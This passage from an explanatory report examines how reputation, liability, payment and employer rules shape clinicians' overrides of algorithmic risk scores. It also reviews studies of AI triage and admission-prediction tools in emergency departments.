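where *U* is the patient's expected benefit, *φ* the weight the doctor puts on it, *r* the value of a reputation for skill, and *β* the probability, in the colleagues' eyes, that the doctor is skilled.

For example, suppose half of the patients with a certain symptom have a serious condition. A skilled doctor's hunch is right 90% of the time and an average doctor's 70% of the time. A wrong diagnosis in either direction lowers the patient's well-being by 100 points, and the test lowers it by 5 points through expense and inconvenience.

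| | Skilled doctor | Average doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from relying on the hunch | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of the test | 5 | 5 |
| Net harm to the patient if the doctor skips the test | 5 | 25 |

Both doctors should order the test, and would do so if colleagues already knew how skilled each of them was. Suppose instead that colleagues don't know, and that either doctor values being thought skilled rather than average as much as 15 points of a patient's well-being. If colleagues take a skipped test as a sign of skill, the skilled doctor gains by skipping it, because patients lose only 5 points on average. The average doctor still orders it, because those patients would lose 25. The colleagues' belief is therefore correct, but one in ten of the skilled doctor's patients gets a wrong diagnosis that the test would have prevented.

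The opposite arrangement, in which skilled doctors test and average ones don't, could not last. Testing would give an average doctor both a better reputation and a more accurate diagnosis, so every average doctor would start testing too.

Reputation has this effect only when it is moderately important. If it is worth 3 points, neither doctor will skip the test for it. If it is worth 40 points, the average doctor will also want to skip the test, so skipping will no longer distinguish the skilled doctor.

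Oddly, this means that a skilled doctor can gain a reason to skip a test when doctors care more about their patients. Suppose reputation is worth 40 points, and then both doctors start to put twice as much weight on the patient's well-being. Relative to that well-being, reputation is now worth only 20 points. The average doctor goes back to testing, so skipping a test is once again a sign of skill, and the skilled doctor has a reason to skip it. Dai and Singh find that fees for testing and fear of lawsuits can backfire in a similar way.

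The model fits a doctor who is deciding whether to open a risk score better than it fits one who has already seen the score. It also assumes a perfect test, but a patient loses less when a doctor ignores a score that is often wrong. Hidden skill can't be the only source of image concerns, because the workers in Almog's study switched less even though their evaluator could see how accurate they were.

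### Judges facing re-election

Public scrutiny made bail judges less likely to override an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who had to run in competitive partisan elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the election, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

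The judges therefore overrode the algorithm less when more people were watching, but this barely changed the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial. That is a little surprising, since Angelova and colleagues found in another study that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges may have been trying to protect their chances of election rather than use the algorithm better. Detaining a high-risk defendant is politically safer, because a crime by a released defendant can become a campaign issue, while nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well.

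Almog points out that scrutiny and incentives changed together in this study. As the election approached, more people paid attention to the judges' decisions, and the judges' jobs depended more on what those people thought. A judge who cared only about keeping the salary might have acted the same way as one who dreaded criticism. To separate the two, researchers would need judges whose decisions became more visible while their jobs were not at risk.

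A recommendation can also protect a decision maker's reputation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases that could have gone either way. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if the person commits a crime.

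### Would clinicians react like the online workers?

Almog expects image concerns to be stronger in ordinary workplaces, where people know their evaluators and will meet them again. A hospital doctor depends on the same colleagues for years for referrals, promotions and respect. But colleagues who have watched someone handle hundreds of patients learn little about that person from one more override. The reassurance in the Upwork experiment was meant to imitate this familiarity. It had no effect, but one message about a worker's record tells an evaluator much less than years of working together.

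What the software records may matter as much as who is watching. Almog's evaluators saw how often workers changed their minds. With the triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe, a nurse who accepts the recommended level has no earlier answer on record, so following the tool need not look like indecision, whereas overriding it stands out.

Mistakes also do far more harm in a hospital, which could make image concerns matter less by comparison. In Almog's model, *λ* is the penalty for taking advice relative to the value of being right. If being right mattered ten times as much to a doctor as to the online workers, and taking advice were equally embarrassing, *λ* would fall from 0.36 to 0.036. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the doctor would then switch to the AI's answer whenever their own confidence was below about 81%, close to the best cutoff of 85%.

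But serious mistakes also damage reputations, especially if the doctor overrode the score. If a patient who was sent home turns out to have had a heart attack, the doctor can point to a low score in their defense, but not to a high one. Doctors who worry about such cases are likely to make fewer downward overrides, even when they have good reasons for them. They may still make upward overrides freely, because an unnecessary admission rarely hurts a doctor's reputation.

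Attitudes may also change as clinicians get used to AI. Yang and colleagues expected the stigma to fade in the coming years, and their survey is already more than two years old. If ignoring AI came to look careless, *λ* would become negative. With a *λ* of −0.10, a doctor would follow an AI that is right 85% of the time unless they were at least 95% sure of their own answer. A doctor who was justifiably 90% sure would follow the AI to avoid looking stubborn, even though their own answer was more likely to be right. Accuracy would fall again, this time because doctors overrode the AI too rarely.

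## What do liability, payment and employer rules reward?

A doctor who overrides a score and is wrong usually faces more blame than one who makes the same mistake by following the score. Lawsuits and employer discipline therefore tend to discourage overrides, especially those that lower the estimated risk, because a missed heart attack is much more likely to lead to a complaint than a needless admission is. Payment can encourage or discourage overrides, depending on what earns or costs the doctor money. Lawmakers in Washington and California have tried to protect clinicians who override software, but California's governor vetoed that state's main bill in 2026.

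### The clinician's payoffs

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient with chest pain whose risk score is either high or low. As before, *H* is the harm of sending home someone who goes on to have an event, and *C* is the burden of a needless admission. A doctor who overrides the score and is wrong may also face extra blame, *M* for a missed event and *N* for a needless admission. The doctor's losses are as follows.

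| Decision | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a high score and admit | 0 | *C* |
| Override a high score and send home | 0 | *H* + *M* |
| Follow a low score and send home | 0 | *H* |
| Override a low score and admit | 0 | *C* + *N* |

In this table, a doctor gets no reward for a correct override, which is often realistic. If a doctor sends home a patient with a high risk score and the patient stays well, nobody has a reason to look at the case again.

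McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give two reasons why a mistake might be worse for decision-makers, such as judges and doctors, when it goes against a recommendation. Overriding may trigger an audit or a backlash. People may also treat the recommended action as their reference point, and losses measured from a reference point tend to weigh more than equal gains.

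Adding the extra blame to the earlier formula for the break-even risk of admission gives

*C* / (*C* + *H* + *M*) after a high score, and

(*C* + *N*) / (*C* + *N* + *H*) after a low score.

If *C* is 1 and *H* is 19, both break-even risks are 5% when there is no extra blame. Suppose missing an event against the score's advice doubles the doctor's loss, so *M* is also 19. The break-even risk after a high score then falls to 2.6%, and a doctor who puts a high-scoring patient's risk at 4% will admit someone who should go home. If a needless admission against the score's advice also doubles the doctor's loss from that admission, so *N* is 1, the break-even risk after a low score rises to 9.5%. A doctor who puts a low-scoring patient's risk at 8% will then send home someone who should stay.

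Blame changes a doctor's decision even when their estimate of the risk stays the same. This distortion is hard to see in hospital records, because a high score also gives the doctor a good reason to raise that estimate.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that extra blame for wrong overrides never makes people follow recommendations less and never improves the outcome, because it leads people to ignore what they know themselves. The blame matters most in uncertain cases, since a doctor who is sure that a patient is well will override a high risk score however harsh the penalty for being wrong.

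The damage from fear of blame can be small. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the person and the algorithm each know one number between 0 and 1, and the bad outcome occurs if the two add up to 1 or more. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a yes-or-no recommendation halves the person's average loss. Five-sixths of that gain would remain even if fear of blame made the person accept every recommendation to play safe. But McLaughlin and Spiess also show that in some settings this distortion is large enough that people would decide better without a recommendation.

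### How mock jurors judge doctors who override

Doctors fear blame whether they follow an algorithm or override it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist predicted that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient then died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others in the study worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the software. Researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors to test which fear is better founded.

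*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story. In the story, an approved AI system advises a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer to give either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. The doctor either accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

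Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The table shows the average ratings. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

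| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the high dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The jurors therefore gave nearly twice as much weight to the AI's advice as to standard practice. A doctor whose AI recommended the standard dose had a strong legal reason to follow it. If the AI recommended the high dose, following it meant departing from standard practice, but the doctor was still slightly better off doing so.

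Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more, but among Americans it seems to have shrunk. In 2023, going against the AI lowered a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points. The second experiment worded its question differently and told participants more about the lawsuit, so opinion may not have changed. German physicians clearly penalized a colleague who gave the high dose against the AI's advice (0.76 points), but the penalty for giving the standard dose against its advice (0.24 points) could easily be due to chance.

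The advice from a HEART score usually matches the standard of care, because the American guideline supports sending low-risk patients home. These results suggest that a doctor who follows the score gets both kinds of protection. However, every participant judged a treatment that had done serious harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about an unnecessary night in the hospital, which would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

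### Radiologists who miss what the software flagged

Another experiment is closer to the everyday use of a risk score. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave participants a case in which a patient or the patient's family sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the participants as "everyday people". The brain bleed case had 652 participants and the cancer case had 682, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

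| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overrode a correct flag was worse off than one who had used no AI. But a radiologist who missed the same abnormality along with the AI was not clearly better off than one without AI, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could be due to chance. Agreeing with the software substantially protected the radiologist only in the brain-bleed case, and only when jurors learned how rarely its negative results were wrong. In the payoff table, *M* is therefore well above zero, but following a low score does little to reduce *H*.

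Suppose a radiologist's break-even risk for ordering further tests is 5%, and the radiologist cares about a miss only because it could mean losing a lawsuit. The flag raises the chance of losing from 56.3% to 72.9%, a relative increase of 29%, which lowers the break-even risk to 3.9%. Radiologists also care about their patients, so the actual change should be smaller, unless they overestimate how harsh jurors are.

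Jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. This seems fair when the AI raises many false alarms, but if half of the scans it flags do show a bleed, a flag is a strong reason to look again. Jurors who knew the 50% figure should have wanted to know how carefully the radiologist had checked the scan.

A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors care about how a radiologist uses AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 mock jurors read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had found nothing. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

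Reading the scan first could therefore make overrides legally safer. It also means that a radiologist who disagreed with the AI would have to change their opinion to follow it, and the online workers in Almog's study were reluctant to change theirs when someone was watching. Both effects would increase overrides.

Baird thinks the present incentives instead discourage clinicians from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird thinks this leads to unnecessary follow-up tests that worry patients and raise costs.

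### Does fear of lawsuits change real decisions?

Mock jurors decide in minutes, without hearing experts or deliberating together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although the likely verdict affects the settlement. These limits make it useful to check whether real changes in malpractice law have changed what doctors do.

Changes in liability rules seem to have had only a small effect on doctors' decisions. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024) reviews the research and cites a literature survey in which most effects were small. Insurance covers most of the financial loss, and doctors typically don't pay higher premiums after losing a case. Currie and colleagues suggest that doctors may mainly want to avoid the unpleasantness of a lawsuit and damage to their reputation. If so, capping the damages that patients can win would not make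 doctors much less afraid of being sued.

Opposite effects may also cancel out in the average. A cap on damages makes doctors less afraid of mistakes, while a rule that makes each defendant pay only for their own share of the harm can make doctors more careful. Studies that combine such reforms could find little effect even if each reform had one.

Courts in many American states used to compare a doctor's care with that state's customary practice, but later began to compare it with national practice. Frakes found that cesarean rates in those states then moved towards the national rate, with no change in infants' health. This suggests that doctors respond to what courts regard as normal, so fewer may override a validated score if courts come to regard following it as normal. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a similar concern among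 legal commentators, who expect that doctors could one day face liability for ignoring AI that has become part of standard care.

### Payment for doing more or less

Payment changes the threshold for treatment whatever the score recommends. Suppose the doctor earns *F* for each admission, measured on the same scale as *C* and *H*. Admission is then worthwhile for the doctor when the risk exceeds

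(*C* − *F*) / (*C* + *H*).

With *C* at 1 and *H* at 19, a fee of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 5% to 2.5%, so the doctor will make more upward overrides and fewer downward ones. If each admission instead costs the doctor 1, because the employer or insurer penalizes spending, the threshold rises to 10% and the effects reverse. At a fee of 1, the threshold is zero and the doctor has a reason to admit everyone.

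In practice, doctors respond to payment incentives. When the American Medicare program for older people merged some of its payment regions, fees rose in some areas and fell in others. Clemens and Gottlieb found that where fees rose, doctors performed more elective procedures, and by a larger percentage than the increase in fees. They found no effect on deaths over four years. Ding and Liu found that providers who received a fixed payment per patient used 12.2% fewer resources than others, with no change in outcomes. Some of that gap may reflect incomplete records, because a provider with a fixed payment has less reason to record every service.

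Incentives can also differ between patients in the same hospital. According to Currie and colleagues, doctors are more likely to admit children with breathing problems if the children have private insurance, which pays more than public insurance, and the gap widens when beds are scarce. Unequal payment might contribute to the mix of over-testing and under-testing that Mullainathan and Obermeyer found, if patients with higher-paying insurance tended to be at lower risk.

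Time pressure can influence doctors' decisions, as money can. Chan found that American emergency doctors grew more likely to admit patients towards the end of a shift, with an increase of 21% in the last hour. The effect disappeared when doctors had enough time to hand patients to the next doctor, so tiredness was probably not the cause. English emergency doctors under pressure to reduce waiting times also admitted more patients, which raised hospital costs by 4.9% without reducing deaths over the following year. If those patients had low risk scores, a researcher counting overrides might have attributed the admissions to distrust of the score.

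Payment has less effect on a doctor who can tell patients apart. In Currie and colleagues' model, the doctor sees a signal that averages +1 for patients who need intensive treatment and −1 for those who don't. The doctor treats patients whose signal exceeds

*threshold* = *b* / *γ*²,

where *γ* is the doctor's diagnostic skill, and *b* depends on payment, the medical benefits and the doctor's beliefs about how common serious illness is. Suppose a fee lowers *b* by 0.4. The threshold falls by 0.4 for a doctor with a skill of 1, but only by 0.1 for a doctor with a skill of 2. A good risk score might therefore weaken the influence of fees, because it would help the doctor tell patients apart. The studies of fees measured treatment and not overrides, so they don't test this.

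Doctors who are paid to follow a risk score might change the score instead of their decision. When England penalized general practitioners (GPs) for having too few patients with controlled blood pressure, the GPs prescribed more drugs. They also repeated tests on patients whose first reading was too high and reported suspiciously many readings exactly at the target. A doctor with a bonus for following the HEART score could similarly adjust the points for a patient's history to fit the decision.

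Some financial penalties have worked well. Gupta estimated that an American program penalizing hospitals for high readmission rates reduced deaths within a year by almost 9%, because hospitals gave patients more intensive care on their first visit. Currie and colleagues contrast this with a New Jersey program that paid doctors to cut the cost of care at participating hospitals. Doctors collected the payments by sending their cheapest patients to those hospitals, which saved no money. The readmission penalty applied to all hospitals, so doctors could not avoid it by choosing where to send patients.

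### When an override needs permission

An employer can discourage overrides more directly than a court can, by requiring clinicians to ask permission or by disciplining those who don't follow the software. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, a California Democrat, said that nurses and other health workers had described bosses who expected them to follow AI recommendations. She said workers risked blame for the result if they followed bad advice and retaliation if they overrode it. Her account is secondhand, and she was promoting a bill that the California Nurses Association co-sponsored. It shows that nurses have complained of pressure, but not how common the pressure is.

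Permission affects decisions differently from blame because it costs something even when the clinician is right. Let *K* be the cost of asking for permission or facing questions afterwards. The break-even risks become

(*C* − *K*) / (*C* + *H*) after a high score, and

(*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *H*) after a low score.

With the same figures as before and a *K* of 0.5, the doctor will send home a high-scoring patient whose risk is below 2.5% and admit a low-scoring patient whose risk is above 7.5%. If *K* rises to 1, the trouble of overriding is as great as the burden of a needless admission, so the doctor will never send home a high-scoring patient, even one who is certainly well. The doctor will still admit a low-scoring patient whose risk is above 10%. A permission rule should therefore eliminate downward overrides before it stops doctors from admitting low-scoring patients who are obviously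 in danger.

This may be what a hospital intends, and Allegheny County's approval rule for child-welfare cases likewise applied only to downward overrides. But a nurse who sees a sepsis warning for a patient whose symptoms have another obvious explanation may find it easier to order the blood tests than to find someone who can cancel the alert, even if the patient doesn't need them.

Hospitals have reasons to want some control over overrides. A hospital may know that its score is more accurate than most of its clinicians, or that reviewers judged most overrides inappropriate, as they did in the Boston study of kidney warnings. It may also need to discipline a clinician who carelessly ignores good advice. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the association reads Ortega's bill as protecting clinicians from "remedial actions" even when an override harmed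 a patient.

### Laws that protect overrides

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on October 9, 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill defines an override as any decision contrary to the output of an AI decision support system. Employers would have to let health professionals override the system promptly whenever they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not punish them for it with dismissal, demotion, a worse schedule or a bad performance review. The protection would also cover professionals who decide whether to approve treatment for health insurers, so an insurer could not punish them for approving care that its software had recommended against. The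 U.S. Senate's text sets penalties of up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeated ones, and would also let workers sue.

Employers would also have to keep data about an individual's overrides confidential. This could reduce the pressure to follow software, but it might also reduce overrides by people who, like Almog's workers, want to look sure of themselves. Hospitals could also find it harder to learn whose overrides help patients. A patient's lawyer could still obtain the data under an exception for malpractice cases, so the bill would lower *K* but leave *M* largely unchanged.

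California went further when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and SB 503 on September 30, 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents them as a way to keep people, rather than algorithms, at the center of healthcare decisions. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. A violation counts as unprofessional conduct. SB 503 requires developers and users of these AI systems to look for bias and reduce it.

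AB 1979 gives clinicians a reason not to accept recommendations automatically, but doesn't protect them if an employer objects to their decision. Ortega's bill, AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited retaliation against workers for overriding a decision support system or for relying on one. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that they weren't responsible for harm from bad advice because a clinician had failed to override it.

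Much of the dispute was about the word "solely". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) shows how the committee's amendments in April narrowed the bill. The earlier version protected workers from retaliation for overriding technology when they judged this appropriate. The amended version prohibited retaliation "based solely" on an override and made clear that workers still had to meet the usual standard of care. This partly answered the hospitals' objection, because an employer could still punish a careless decision. But when Newsom vetoed the bill, he called the "solely" standard impractical and said the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

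Both objections have some force. If a nurse overrides an alert, the patient deteriorates and the employer punishes the nurse, they will disagree about whether the punishment was for poor care or for the override. Someone has to decide whether a competent nurse could have made the same choice. If the rule bars only punishment that is "solely" for an override, an employer could defeat many valid complaints by finding a second reason. Removing the word might leave the hospital unable to act against someone who overrides recklessly. The standard-of-care clause deals with recklessness better than "solely" does, but only if the person applying it understands medicine.

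The veto also leaves developers and hospitals free to argue that a clinician should have caught the software's mistake. This gives clinicians a reason to override advice they doubt, while their employer may give them a reason to follow it. The California Medical Association opposed the bill along with the hospitals, so doctors were not united behind it. In April the opponents had complained that it would impose new disclosure requirements even on medication alerts and well-established clinical scores.

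### Which pressures increase overrides?

The table shows the expected effects when a high score recommends admission or testing and a low score recommends sending the patient home.

| Pressure | Upward overrides | Downward overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a missed event after overriding a high score | No direct effect | Fewer |
| Blame for a missed event after following a low score | More | No direct effect |
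| Payment for each admission or test | More | Fewer |
| Fixed payment per patient, or penalties for spending | Fewer | More |
| Permission or discipline for any override | Fewer | Fewer |
| Legal protection for overriding | More | More |

The first two rows show that liability favors caution rather than the score. It encourages doctors to follow a high score but gives them little reason to trust a low one, because agreeing with the software protected mock defendants only weakly. The evidence on payment is the strongest because it comes from real doctors treating real patients, although none of it measures overrides directly. There are complaints about employer discipline and a plausible mechanism for its effect, but no measurement of that effect.

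These pressures can also offset each other for some patients but not others. Suppose a doctor's employer penalizes admissions (an *F* of −1) and the doctor also fears blame for overriding a high score (an *M* of 19). After a high score, the break-even risk is 2/39, or 5.1%, close to the 5% that is best for patients. After a low score, only the employer's penalty applies, and the doctor admits only patients whose risk is at least 10%.

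## What happens when AI triage tools reach emergency departments?

After three American emergency departments introduced an AI triage tool, nurses identified more of the patients who needed critical care and rated fewer patients as urgent. Nurses who usually accepted the tool's advice did better than the tool alone, and those who often overrode it did worse. In New York, a model predicted hospital admissions slightly better than nurses did. Doctors testing another AI tool used it less as their shifts went on. None of these studies varied pay, reputation, liability or employer rules, so they can't show how much those factors matter.

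### One patient at the triage desk

Suppose the 54-year-old woman with chest pain arrives at a hospital that uses the tool Levin and colleagues describe. The nurse asks the usual questions and records the patient's main complaint and vital signs. Hinson, who helped develop the tool, says in Brooks's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that the developers deliberately chose facts that triage nurses already collect. The software adds any current medical problems from the patient's record, such as high blood pressure.

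When the nurse moves to the next screen, the model estimates the woman's risks, which might be 1% for intensive care or death in the hospital, 0.2% for emergency surgery and 20% for admission. Each hospital has its own model and thresholds. If this hospital's model recommends level 2 only when the chance of intensive care or death is above 4%, her 1% is too low, and her 20% chance of admission might put her at level 3.

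The nurse sees the recommended triage level of 3 with a short explanation, perhaps that the patient's age raised the risk estimate and normal vital signs lowered it. The software bases the explanation on Shapley values, which split the difference between the patient's estimate and the average estimate into a contribution from each fact used.

The nurse may still want a 2, because the woman's pain could come from her heart and she may look pale and sweaty, which is not among the model's inputs. If the nurse enters a 2, researchers can later count it as an upward override of one level.

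Hinson says most hospitals using the tool let nurses change its recommended triage level by only one. At these hospitals, a nurse who thinks a patient rated 4 by the tool belongs at level 2 can move the patient only to level 3. The records therefore understate the strongest disagreements, and a patient whose urgency the tool badly underestimates may wait too long.

The level determines where the woman goes next. Level 2 patients get priority, while level 3 patients usually join the ordinary queue, which has the longest waits. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them without a bed. So a nurse could move a patient from level 3 to level 4 to shorten the wait, even while agreeing with the tool about the risk.

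### Three departments before and after

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) studied this tool at three departments in the northeastern United States. It compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in total. Nurses placed 78.8% of patients needing critical care at level 1 or 2 before adoption and 83.1% after. The table shows how the levels changed for all patients, calculated from counts reported by Levin and colleagues.

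| Triage level | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses caught more critically ill patients while giving fewer patients a level 1 or 2 than before, so the improvement did not come from rating everyone as more urgent. If 3% of patients needed critical care in both periods, nurses missed about 13 fewer of these patients per 10,000 visits and raised about 250 fewer false alarms. They apparently became better at distinguishing patients who needed critical care from those who did not, unless the patients differed between the two periods.

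Patients also moved through the departments faster, with the median stay falling from 311 minutes to 292. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, the largest reductions were for critically ill patients, who reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Chest pain became more common among patients at low-urgency levels, so a woman like the one in the example would have been more likely than before to get a 4.

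The before-and-after design doesn't rule out other explanations. The 180 days before a launch and the 180 days after it fall in opposite halves of the year, so winter illnesses could affect one period more than the other. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The pandemic was also changing who came to the hospital during the whole study. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, rated a similar evaluation by Hinson and colleagues as having a serious risk of bias, mainly because it had no control group.

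Even the main result may depend partly on triage, because doctors decide who goes to intensive care, and a patient assigned to level 2 may be more likely to be sent there than an identical patient assigned to level 3. Taylor and colleagues also did not test whether better triage improved patients' health after they left the department.

The diagnostics company Beckman Coulter funded the study. Its parent company, Danaher, also owns the company that sells the tool and employs Levin and Hinson, who are both entitled to royalties. The figures could still be correct, but it would be very useful for researchers with no stake in the tool to repeat the study.

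### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who agreed often generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who agreed less often always underperformed it.

The first group's result suggests that the nurses' overrides added information. A nurse who accepts every recommendation performs exactly as well as the tool, so any improvement must come from the cases where the nurse disagreed with it. This holds only if the nurse did better overall, because raising patients' levels at random would also catch more of the critically ill, but with more false alarms.

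The same pattern could appear even if no nurse ever looked at the screen, so it does not show that the other nurses should agree with the tool more. Suppose triage is a yes-or-no decision and the tool is right 80% of the time. Nurse A is right 90% of the time and nurse B 60%, and their mistakes are independent of the tool's. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
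| Agrees with the tool | 74 | 56 |
| Disagrees and is right | 18 | 12 |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 8 | 32 |
| Right overall | 90 | 60 |

Neither nurse A nor nurse B has used the tool, but nurse A agrees with it more often and performs better than it does, while nurse B agrees less often and does worse. Two accurate sources will often agree because both are often right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the first group may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool).

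Suppose a manager presses nurse B to agree with the tool as often as nurse A does, so B drops 18 of the 44 overrides. If B drops them at random, B's accuracy rises from 60% to about 68%, which is below the tool's 80%. But if B drops all 12 correct overrides and six wrong ones, accuracy falls to 54%. That could happen if B's correct overrides are the hardest to justify to a manager, for example because they were based on how a patient looked.

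Some nurses may also disagree with the tool more often because they see different patients. A nurse who works mostly at night, or in the department with the most complicated cases, could disagree more and make more mistakes without being less skilled. To find out whether agreeing more would help, researchers would have to encourage randomly chosen nurses to do so.

### Predicting admissions in New York

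Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, tested whether nurses' judgment could improve a model's predictions. At six Mount Sinai hospitals, 574 triage nurses answered a yes-or-no computer prompt about whether each patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model trained on earlier visits. The hospitals were not using the model in their live workflow, so the nurses were not overriding it.

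| | Nurses | Model (30% threshold) | Model (50% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Predicted admissions that were correct | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that every patient would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were, but useless for planning beds. At the 30% threshold, the model did better than the nurses on every measure in the table, which is more convincing than accuracy alone. At a threshold that matched the nurses' specificity, the model's sensitivity would have been about 75%, compared with their 65%.

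Adding the nurses' answers to the model did not improve accuracy. Nover and colleagues gave the nurse and the model one vote each, with a 50% threshold for the model, and predicted an admission only if both voted for it. This combination was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model alone.

But that is a weak test of whether the nurses knew anything the model didn't. With two votes, "more than half" means both, so a nurse could cancel a predicted admission but never add one. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 40% chance of admission each. The nurses predict admission for 400 of them, of whom 220 are admitted, and discharge for the other 600, of whom 180 are admitted. The model predicts discharge for all 1,000, so the combined vote does too, and both are right about 600. A rule that followed the nurses for these patients would be right about 640.

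The model's inputs included the triage level the nurses had assigned and the notes they had written, and the triage level was one of the strongest single predictors. This fits Dawes's view that people are better at collecting and coding facts than at combining them. The result therefore doesn't show that a hospital could do without the nurses' judgment.

Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which a simple score predicted admission better than nurses did overall, but nurses did better than the score when they were more confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they were certain. The New York study could not test this because its nurses could answer only yes or no.

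The outcome being predicted, admission, was itself a doctor's decision. A nurse or a model that predicts admissions well has learned what doctors usually do, which may include admitting patients who could safely go home. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes live testing as the next step.

### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

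Even an accurate tool has no effect if clinicians don't open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) summarized a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models. For four weeks, doctors in one of two parallel emergency units could use it. The study covered 1,138 patients, and expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

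Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Separately, each extra hour on shift lowered a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

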